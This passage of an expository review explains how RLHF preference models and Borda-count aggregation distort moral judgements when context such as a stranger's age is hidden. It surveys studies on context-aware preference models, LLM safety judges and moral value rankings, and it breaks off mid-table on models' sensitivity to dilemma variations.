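*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) first considers training with no penalty for departing from the starting model. If 51% of raters prefer one response to another, and the preference model reflects this accurately, the best policy always gives the preferred response. A context effect then changes the policy only if it moves the pooled share of raters who prefer that response across 50%.

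With the usual penalty, the optimal policy depends on the starting model and on the score gap divided by the strength of the penalty, written as τ earlier and as β from here on. The undetermined constant doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't affect the policy. The context effect does. In log-odds,

change in the policy = change in the starting model + (slope in the preference model)/β.

With β = 0.1, the policy's slope is ten times the preference model's. The table shows how this changes three context effects if the starting model gives stepping in and walking away equal probability in both situations.

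| Share of raters choosing to step in | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.25 | Policy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.9% → 61.1% | 38.9% → 61.1% | 14% → 86% | 1% → 99% |
| 60% → 85% | 60% → 85% | 84% → 99.9% | 98% → almost 100% |
| 10% → 30% | 10% → 30% | 0.02% → 3% | almost 0% → 0.02% |

In the first row, a rise of 22 percentage points among the raters becomes an almost complete reversal in the policy's recommendations. In the second row, the effect among the raters is larger, at 25 points, but the policy's behaviour barely changes when β = 0.1 because it was already recommending stepping in 98% of the time. In the third row, support among the raters triples, but the policy still almost never recommends stepping in.

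A test of the policy's recommendations could therefore overstate or miss a context effect that the preference model had learned accurately. In the second row, the effect raises the log-odds from 4 to 17. But nobody could measure this increase by sampling responses, because the policy would recommend walking away only about once in 34 million attempts.

The starting model's bias can also hide an effect. Suppose it recommends stepping in only 1% of the time, whoever the victim is. With β = 1, the effect in the first row changes the policy's rate from 0.6% to 1.6%. With β = 0.1, and the same raters and preference model, the rate changes from about 0.01% to 48%. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy reproduces the preference model's shares when β = 1 and the starting model gives the responses equal probability, a condition they consider practically impossible for a real language model.

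They also looked for strong leanings in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the preference model's choices were more evenly divided. The researchers suspect this is partly due to length, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so longer responses are usually less probable. Two responses can differ enormously in probability and both recommend stepping in, so the experiment doesn't show that the starting models strongly favour one recommendation over another.

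Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over different responses. In theory, this makes the policy match the preference model's shares exactly. Their first attempt, with OPT-1.3B, produced very unnatural text, so they applied the new term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the old penalty for the rest. This lowered the mismatch between the policy's and the preference model's choices, where zero is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A considerable mismatch remained.

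Developers may not want a model to match the raters' split exactly. A chatbot that did would tell 61% of bystanders to help the child and 39% to walk away, even though they had all described the same situation. It may be more sensible to always give the advice that most raters support. Matching the split makes more sense when the aim is to show a user how opinion is divided or to simulate a population.

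But always giving the better-supported advice makes it more important that the pooled effect has the right direction. In the example with 60% of raters at a slope of 0.5 and 40% at a slope of −2, the pooled share falls from 50% to 42% when the stranger is a child. With β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the policy recommends stepping in half the time for an adult and only 4% of the time for a child, although most raters were more willing to recommend it for a child.

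## Averaging when the situation is left out of the data

Now suppose the prompt describes only someone threatening a stranger in the street, so the stranger's age is hidden context. For simplicity, assume that 40% of raters picture a child, 60% picture an able adult, and raters who picture the same stranger agree on the value of each response.

| Response | Value to raters who picture a child (40%) | Value to raters who picture an adult (60%) | Average value |
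|---|---|---|---|
| Step in | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Call for help | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Walk away | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

The last column shows the expected utility of each response, which is its value averaged over the situations raters might be picturing. Stepping in has the highest expected utility by a wide margin, because it matters so much when the stranger is a child.

Comparisons don't record those values. Raters who picture a child rank stepping in first, calling for help second, and walking away last. The 60% who picture an adult rank them in the opposite order. The data therefore shows the same 60% majority for walking away over calling for help, calling for help over stepping in, and walking away over stepping in.

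A preference model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores walking away at 0.27, calling for help at 0 and stepping in at −0.27. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by average value. With β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the optimal policy recommends walking away 93% of the time and stepping in 0.4% of the time.

### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this reversal follows from a general rule. When something hidden influences the choices, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda counts. For N responses, the Borda count of a response a is

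Borda count(a) = (1/N) × the sum over every response b of p(a,b),

where p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. The sum includes a's comparison with itself, which counts as one half. In the street example the counts are:

- stepping in: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.43
- calling for help: (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.50
- walking away: (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predictions match how often each response wins on average. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against any given opponent. If one response wins more often on average than another, the model can match both figures only by scoring it higher. (The small penalty on large scores changes the sums slightly but not the order.)

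The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. In the formal setup, a rater always chooses the response they value more and is equally likely to choose either in a tie. But the proof uses only the pooled shares, so the result also holds if individual raters choose inconsistently.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the central identity appears in Zermelo's work, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. The paper also gives a version that doesn't assume uniform sampling and weights each opponent by how often it appears in the comparisons.

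Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the split. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the street example, walking away wins two contests, calling for help wins one and stepping in wins none. The order is the same as before, but the training data no longer records the votes of the 40% who pictured a child.

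### Ranks instead of values

Borda count can also be calculated from ranks alone, so it loses information about how strongly raters prefer one response to another. For each way of picturing the stranger, the best of the three responses scores 0.83, the middle one 0.50 and the worst 0.17, and the Borda count is the average of these scores over the raters. Stepping in gets 0.4 × 0.83 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.43, as before. The result would be the same if raters who pictured a child valued stepping in at 3 or at 1,000 instead of 10, because it would still be their first choice.

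Ignoring extreme values is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparing how strongly different people feel is also difficult.

These defences are weaker when the hidden fact is about the situation. The same rater might picture a child today and an adult tomorrow, and she could say herself that a mistake about the child is worse. She doesn't need to compare her judgements with another rater's to see this.

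If the prompt states the stranger's age, the conflict disappears. The child and the adult then have separate prompts, and all the raters of each prompt agree. Expected utility and Borda count both rank stepping in first for the child and walking away first for the adult. If raters who all read "child" still disagreed, the two methods could again produce different rankings.

Giving the best response in each situation is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average. A developer who knew the average values but not the stranger's age would always recommend stepping in, which is worth 4.0. The comparisons favour walking away, which is worth 1.2. Leaving out the age therefore lowers the average by 1.2 points even with perfect knowledge of the average values, and relying on comparisons lowers it by another 2.8.

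### How other responses affect the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on its competitors, so the order of two responses can change when developers add a third. Suppose they add two clumsier versions of the advice to step in, and every rater ranks both just below the original, whoever they picture. Walking away beats these versions only 60% of the time, because raters who picture a child rank even clumsy advice to step in above walking away. With five responses, the Borda count of stepping in rises to 0.66, while walking away is at 0.58 and calling for help at 0.54. Stepping in has moved from last to first, although no rater has changed how they rank the original three responses.

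Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a natural problem for language models, because responses sampled from a model often include several versions of the same answer. Whether a preference model favours stepping in might then depend on how many versions of that answer the language model happened to produce.

They also note that Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide opinion. An omitted fact can make a response look divisive even if everyone would agree about it once they knew the fact. In the pooled data, some raters rank stepping in first and others rank it last, only because they imagined different strangers.

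Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who pictured a child claimed to prefer calling for help to stepping in, the Borda count of calling for help would rise to 0.63, putting it first. These raters value calling for help at 2 and walking away at 0, so they would get a better result by hiding their favourite. The data would then understate how much a child's presence makes people favour stepping in.

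Borda count does respect unanimity. If every rater prefers calling for help to filming the attack for fun, whatever stranger they picture, then calling ranks higher in every case and so has the higher average rank. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to argue that a shared concern for safety can survive the pooling of otherwise different preferences. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that Borda count can put a "dominated option" first. This is true if "dominated" means having a lower expected utility than an alternative, as walking away does. But under the theorem's assumptions, Borda count can't put an option first if there is a single alternative that everybody prefers to it.

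### When comparisons recover the average values

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which comparisons do rank responses by expected utility. A response's deviation is the difference between its value to a particular rater and its average value. Their Theorem 3.2 requires the deviations of all responses to be independent and to follow the same distribution, along with a mild condition that rules out odd cases. Random lapses of attention might satisfy this if they are as likely to affect the value of one response as another.

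An omitted moral fact usually shifts the scores of several actions at once, and by very different amounts. In the street example, picturing a child raises the score for stepping in to 6 points above its average, raises calling for help by 0.6 and lowers walking away by 1.2.

Comparisons can give the wrong ranking even when the majority prefers the option with higher expected utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. The second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority of 60% prefers the first option to each of the others, and 90% prefer the second to the third, so the majority always favours the option with the higher average. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, which puts the second option first because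 it beats the third by such a large majority.

Theorem 3.4 shows that no method of analysing the same data can solve the problem in general. The proof uses two options, stepping in and walking away. Suppose half the raters picture a child and half picture an adult, and walking away is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, stepping in is worth 3 with a child and −1 with an adult, an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 with a child and −3 with an adult, an average of −1. In both worlds, half the raters choose to step in and half choose to walk away. The datasets are identical, so any method gives the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong in at least one world.

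Developers also can't rely on measuring how much raters' preferences vary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that the usual estimators can't recover this variation from anonymous comparisons.

A poor fit to a Bradley–Terry model suggests that something is missing from the data. No set of scores fits the street example exactly. The 60% majorities for walking away over calling and for calling over stepping in would imply a 69% majority for walking away over stepping in, but the actual majority is 60%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when pooled choices fit such a model. A good fit doesn't show that the data are complete, because with only two responses, as in the proof of Theorem 3.4, some pair of scores always fits.

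### Asking the same rater several times

Theorem 3.4 applies to data in which each rater makes one comparison. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study data in which the same person compares the same pair repeatedly. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so someone who chooses "stepping in" nine times out of ten prefers it more strongly than someone who chooses it six times out of ten. Under this assumption, developers can estimate the strength of each person's preference from the repeated choices and average the strengths.

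The obvious estimate is the log-odds of each person's choices, but this is infinite if the person always chooses the same response. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods replaces it with a finite estimate. If someone chooses stepping in W times out of d, the estimate is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where a bracket counts as zero if there are no choices of that kind. Four choices out of five give 1.08, and five out of five give 2.28. An individual estimate may be far off, but the error that remains after averaging over many people shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect.

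The result depends on people wavering less the stronger their preferences are. In the proof of Theorem 3.4, raters never waver, so repeating the question would add no information. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by assuming that values lie within fixed limits, so nobody's choice is ever certain. Real choices may be closer to certain than that. Participants in the kidney studies rarely wavered on the easy choices, so a few repeats would do little to distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

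People who recognise a repeated question may also remember their earlier answer and give it again. When the question omits a fact, such as a stranger's age, repeated ratings help only if the rater pictures the same stranger each time. Current datasets rarely contain repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, which had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. Stating the stranger's age in the prompt would be much easier than collecting repeated ratings.

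### A test with two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the Borda count prediction on artificial data in which some options had a fixed value and others were equally likely to be worth a lot or nothing. The uncertain options had the highest average values, but Borda count ranked them near the middle. The fitted scores closely followed Borda count.

They also trained preference models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. In one half, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other, the less harmful one. A model trained on both halves gets no input showing which instruction a rater was following. The researchers then gave each model 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into doing something harmful.

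| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without the instruction | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gave the harmful response the higher score about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness, but it was far better at recognising helpful answers. Any compromise between the two instructions might have given a similar intermediate result, so the experiment is clearer evidence for the effect of hiding the instruction than for the theorem.

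The researchers had to alter the data to get this result. The harmlessness half mostly contained prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so models trained on the original data could infer from the prompt which instruction applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the relabelling also added noise.

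The result on the original data is perhaps more encouraging, since it suggests that a missing fact does less damage when other details indicate it. If a prompt places the threat outside a primary school without stating the stranger's age, the stranger is more likely to be a child, and both the raters and the model can respond to the school.

### Weights that change with the situation

A similar problem arises when developers measure people's moral views in generic scenarios and apply them to specific ones. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, examine systems that combine the verdicts of several moral theories. If 60% of people in a survey favour utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and 40% favour a rule-based theory, the system could weight the theories' scores by 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil argue that these weights should depend on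 the situation, because a theory can be less reliable in some situations than in others.

In one thought experiment, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The insulin could save many lives if the blockade continues, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict whether it will.

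To allow for this, Szabo and Modgil multiply each theory's weight by a reliability factor that can differ between rooms, then rescale the weights for each room so that they add up to one. In their first example, utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a rule about rescuing people in danger scores them 0 and 3. A reliability factor of 0.1 lowers utilitarianism's weight for the left room from 0.6 to 0.13, and the robot saves the patient. It would have done so anyway, because with the original weights the right room already scores 1.2 and the left room 0.6.

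In their second example, the adjustment does change the decision. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each act. Two-level utilitarianism follows an established rule if there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. It has a rule in favour of saving the patient but none about insulin. Each calculation has a reliability of 0.1, and the rule has a reliability of 1.

| Theory | Weight for left room | Score for left room | Weight for right room | Score for right room |
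|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, yet the robot chooses the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to favour an option that every theory scores higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that violations are possible whenever a method meets two conditions. First, the context can produce any set of weights. Second, under some set of weights, an option beats its rival if one theory scores the option higher than another theory scores the rival. Because the first condition allows any weights, the proof shows that violations can occur but not that they would be common.

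Szabo and Modgil interpret the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox rather than a mistake. In this paradox, a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

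The comparison is partly right. If both rooms have the same weights, the left room wins by one point whatever they are. The reversal therefore comes from using different weights for the two rooms, just as the reversal at Berkeley came from men and women applying to different departments.

But unlike the Berkeley comparison, the robot's choice also depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. If we add one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores, they become 2 and 1. The theory still favours the left room by the same amount, but the weighted averages are now 2.80 for the left and 2.74 for the right, so the robot saves the insulin. Nobody could add a constant to an admission rate, because it has a natural zero. Unless the theories' scores also have a meaningful zero, an arbitrary choice of scale decides which room the robot saves. A preference model's scores have the same weakness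 when someone compares them across prompts.

The intuition behind the example is compatible with the Pareto principle. The patient will certainly die without help, while the insulin may make no difference. A theory that gives weight to consequences could reflect this by giving the left room a lower score. If the room's score under two-level utilitarianism were below 3, that theory would favour the patient, and the theories would no longer agree.

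A closer parallel to Simpson's paradox can occur with numerical ratings. Suppose the prompts omit whether the attacker has a knife. Raters who picture no knife give calling for help an average of 4.5 and stepping in 4.0, while raters who picture a knife give them 3.0 and 2.0. Both groups rate calling higher. But if 80% of the ratings for stepping in come from people who picture no knife, and 80% of the ratings for calling come from people who picture one, pooling reverses the order, with averages of 3.6 for stepping in and 3.3 for calling. The ratings might split this way if advice to step in makes readers imagine a less dangerous attacker. Pairwise comparisons reduce this risk, because each rater probably imagines the same attacker for both responses.

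Szabo and Modgil's broader warning about generic scenarios doesn't depend on the paradox. They describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. People might say it should swerve. But if the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and one pedestrian, the fatal swerve may go beyond what morality requires. An extra option like this can be a good reason to change a moral judgement, unlike the clumsy versions of advice that changed the Borda counts. Szabo and Modgil don't test this on people or claim that their formulas describe how people adjust their views.

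### Judging advice without knowing the user

How much an omitted fact matters depends on what judges assume when they don't have it. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this with advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question was how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat slightly less and exercise more is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but could be dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

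The researchers asked people with professional experience in health care or financial advice to write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of the same responses from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each profile, so any change in a response's score came from the profile.

| Advice from | Without a profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
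|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, giving the judge the user's profile lowered the average score by about two points, from safe to somewhat unsafe. In every row, the score without a profile was higher than the average of the three scores with profiles, by about 0.4 to 1.0 points, so the judge was not averaging over an equal mix of these users. It seems to have scored health advice as if the user were close to the low-vulnerability profile. Human raters who imagine a typical user could make the same mistake, in which case collecting more of their ratings wouldn't make the data reflect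 vulnerable users.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the question and collected new responses. For highly vulnerable users, the score from a judge given the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Each profile contained 14 facts, so even a user who mentioned five left out most of them, whereas in the street example only the age is hidden. The chatbots may also have failed to use the facts they were given.

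The choice of facts made no significant difference. The researchers started with either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to disclose. For health advice, the two lists had an average of 4.5 of their top five facts in common. People may not disclose what they say they would, especially about debt or mental illness.

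Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The judge's ratings may have been too sensitive to profiles written to show vulnerability, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The study also did not train a preference model, but it shows that a judge's rating of the same words can change by two points out of seven when the judge is given facts that raters often don't have.

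### Averages that look more consistent than their parts

Averaging over situations can also make judgements look more orderly than they are in any one situation. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty or fairness. They paired every principle with every other, making 21 comparisons, and repeated these at six levels of severity and with the acts in both orders. This gave 12 sets for each model and 60 in total.

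They then tested whether the choices in each set fitted a ranking of the principles. If a model usually judges x worse than y, and y worse than z, it should usually judge x worse than z. This was always true in 36 of the 60 sets. A stricter test required the model to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and only eight sets passed. Another test allowed the model to switch between several rankings from one choice to the next, and 13 sets passed.

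When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first test and the test that allowed switching. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and those of loyalty as least bad, similar to how most people answered in earlier research. Yet none of Gemini's 12 separate sets had passed the switching test. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

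An invented example with three principles shows how this can happen.

| Probability of judging | Mild violations | Severe violations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worse than sanctity | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Sanctity worse than loyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Care worse than loyalty | 10% | 98% | 54% |

Among mild violations, those of care are judged worse than those of sanctity, sanctity worse than loyalty, and loyalty worse than care, so no ranking fits. Among severe violations, the cycle reverses. The averages still give a neat ranking of care, sanctity and loyalty. Someone who saw only the averages in the last column would conclude that the model had stable values and that severity could be ignored.

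Wasson and colleagues call the consistency of the averages an artefact. That may be too strong, because they averaged over the order of presentation as well as severity. Severity is morally relevant, so a model might reasonably rank principles differently when violations are worse. It has no such reason to respond to the order in which two acts are presented, but reversing that order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging the two orders is a standard way to cancel a bias towards whichever act comes first, so some of the consistency could reflect a real tendency that this bias had hidden. Averaging over order separately at each level of severity would help to distinguish such a tendency from an artefact.

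The shared ranking may also reflect the severity of the acts rather than the principles they violated. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so a model that simply chose the more serious act would tend to put care first and loyalty last. The researchers read the models' probabilities before any reasoning, and models that can deliberate might answer more consistently.

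## Tests of preference models and of language models tuned on ratings

The calculations so far assumed that preference models fit their data perfectly. A real model may give too little weight, or none, to a fact in its input, such as an attacker having a knife. Researchers can check this directly by changing such facts, but they more often test finished chatbots, whose answers also depend on the rest of their training.

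### Do preference models use the context they receive?

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues divide the task into two steps. A model has to work out which situation the user is in, and then judge the responses for that situation. They prove that the error in the gap between two responses' scores can't be larger than the sum of two terms, one for each step:

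error in the gap ≤ Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Both sums run over the situations z that the prompt leaves open. Here p(z) is the probability of a situation, Δ(z) is the true gap between the two responses in that situation, and hats mark the model's estimates. The first sum measures the model's error in judging the responses within each situation, and the second measures its error in estimating how probable each situation is.

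One prompt doesn't say whether the threatened stranger is a child. Stepping in was worth 10 points more than walking away if the stranger was a child (a 40% chance) and 2 points less if the stranger was an adult, so the true average gap is 2.8. If a model estimates the gaps as 8 and −2 and puts the chance of a child at only 20%, its average gap is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, so it scores the two responses equally. Misjudging the responses accounts for 0.8 points of the 2.8-point error and misjudging how likely the stranger is to be a child accounts for the other 2.0, so this model would gain more from learning the stranger's age than from better moral judgement.

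The formula describes preference models as if they estimated these probabilities separately, which ordinary ones don't. Its target is also the average value over situations, which pooled comparisons generally fail to recover because they lead to a Borda ranking. The split is still useful for deciding what to test. If the prompt states the situation fully, the second error disappears, and the test can measure whether the model judges correctly when given the facts.

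Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two responses, but their contexts differ, so that a different response is better in each. In one pair, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other for the effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the context can't pick the better response more than 50% of the time.

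Each context was either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion directly specifies what the response should do. A scenario describes the user's circumstances, such as a pupil writing for a nutrition class, and the model must infer what matters. People checked 100 examples of each kind and agreed with the intended answers 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The researchers also ran a harsher test on 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. They added an instruction saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed it perfectly would reverse its choices, so 77% agreement with the users would become 23%.

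| Model | Correct with a criterion | Correct with a scenario | Agreement with Arena users | The same, when told to favour bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (preference model) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 77.1% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM (preference model) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral RM after further training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 77.2% | 51.8% |

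The two ordinary preference models clearly used the added context in the first test, but they did worse with scenarios than with criteria. This gap matters for moral judgement because a detail such as "the attacker has a knife" is more like a scenario. It states a fact, and the model must work out how that fact bears on each response.

In the harsher test, the instruction hardly changed UltraRM's choices. This may be better evidence of how the model handles unusual instructions than of how it handles moral facts. Developers train preference models to give good responses high scores, and nothing in that training prepares the models to do the opposite when asked. The general-purpose language models, which the researchers simply asked to rate the responses, followed the instruction much better.

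The last row shows Mistral RM after the researchers trained it further on about 34,000 examples, most of them from their own matched pairs. The training examples came from the same generator as the test examples, which probably inflates the result. But accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate dataset by other researchers, so the model had learned something more general. Preference models therefore seem to neglect context partly because of their training data. If most training examples have one response that is better in nearly any situation, a model can predict the ratings well without learning to take the situation into account.

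In another experiment, GPT-4 Turbo chose between the responses as each of five invented users would, and the further-trained model predicted those choices. Without user profiles, its accuracy averaged 52.8% but ranged from 78.0% for one user to 31.3% for another, well below chance. Its predictions in effect suited a particular kind of user. With the profiles, average accuracy rose to 80.3%. It was 76.2% with profiles that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of each user's earlier choices, and 63.7% with profiles inferred from only two. These results suggest that a few ratings per person could reveal much of what anonymous pooling discards. But GPT-4 Turbo both played the users and inferred their profiles, and real people may be harder to summarise.

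All these tests can miss context effects because they count a model as correct if the right response gets the higher score, however small the margin. A model whose score gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1 does as well as one whose gap moves from 5 to −5. Many morally relevant facts also weaken a preference without reversing it. If a knife lowers the share of raters who choose stepping in from 88% to 60%, most raters still choose it, so a model that favoured stepping in and ignored the knife would be marked correct both times. To detect this failure, a tester would have to compare the model's predicted shares with the raters' shares.

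Each matched pair also has one right answer by design, so the pairs can't show what happens when raters who read the same context disagree. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer preference models may use context better.

### A driving policy trained on two people's judgements

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) traces human judgements from comparisons to a trained policy. The policy controls a self-driving car that can't brake in time and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 of these situations and described each to the policy as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction.

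Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry preference model to these choices and trained the policy on a mixture of the model's scores (weighted 0.7) and a fixed safety reward (0.3). They then checked how often the policy followed a written rule to hit as few pedestrians as possible.

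The policy followed the rule in 42.5% of the test situations. When the researchers trained it on a reward they had designed instead of on human feedback, it reached 90.3%. The second figure is a peak during training, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded heroism and that the policy accurately learned this preference, departing from the rule in favour of self-sacrifice in about half of the situations. Ordinary people may well favour self-sacrifice, since "more ethically appropriate" could mean either admirable or required.

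Their evidence doesn't establish this explanation. They don't break down the raters' choices, so it is unclear how often either rater preferred self-sacrifice. They also suggest that raters were reluctant to redirect harm, which would favour staying on course, whereas heroism would sometimes require a swerve. The policy did swerve right but never left, although swerving left was correct under the rule in 100 of the 200 situations. Neither heroism nor reluctance to redirect harm explains this difference, unless the situations happened to put different kinds of people on the two sides.

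A simpler possibility is that the preference model learned badly. The researchers' training curves show its scores levelling off while the policy's performance under the rule kept falling. They attribute this to overfitting to noise in the ratings, which would mean the preference model hadn't faithfully learned what its raters think. Checking it against comparisons it hadn't seen would help test this. Accuracy under the casualty rule isn't a suitable test, because even a perfect copy of the raters' judgements would score badly if the raters rejected the rule.

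The experiment shows that adding human ratings can move a policy far from a rule its designers wrote down. That is a failure if the raters were there to apply the rule, but it may not be if they were there to show what people think a car should do. Two raters are far too few to show what people think.

### What a chatbot's answers can reveal

Chatbots are much easier to test than preference models, because companies let the public use chatbots but usually keep preference models private. However, the results are harder to interpret. A chatbot learns about knives and children from text before anyone rates its responses. Developers then show it examples of good answers, and some also train it on written principles or other models' judgements. If its moral judgements depend on context as people's do, any of these stages could be the cause. If they don't, the preference model could still have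 learned the effect, which was then lost when the chatbot was trained on the preference model's scores.

Sauter and Schirmer provide an example of this difficulty. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B followed people's reactions to vivid suffering well, despite agreeing poorly with people on the original stories. According to Sauter and Schirmer's table of training methods, it was trained only on written examples, without preference ratings. Its humanlike shifts therefore can't be credited to a preference model of its own, although some of the written examples were synthetic and may have carried over tendencies from other models that had been trained on ratings.

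Two other models in the study, Zephyr-7B-beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct, started from the same base model as OpenHermes. All three agreed with people about equally often on the original stories, but their shifts matched the human shifts to very different degrees. Later training therefore seems to affect how a model responds to context. The three models differ in both training data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

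### Do language models shift as people do?

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas with up to three variations each. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams. In the third, the hostages are "your family". The researchers gave each version to each model 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers.

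The table shows how many percentage points each variation added to the probability of choosing to break the moral rule, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The human survey covered 20 of the dilemmas. The models' averages come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

| Change to the story | People | 15 open models | 7 closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out good consequences | 8.3 (4 to 13) | 11.1 | 9.1 |
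| Describing suffering vividly | 10.5 (4 to 18) | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Involving someone close | 12.2 (5 to 19) | 4.8 | 6.3 |

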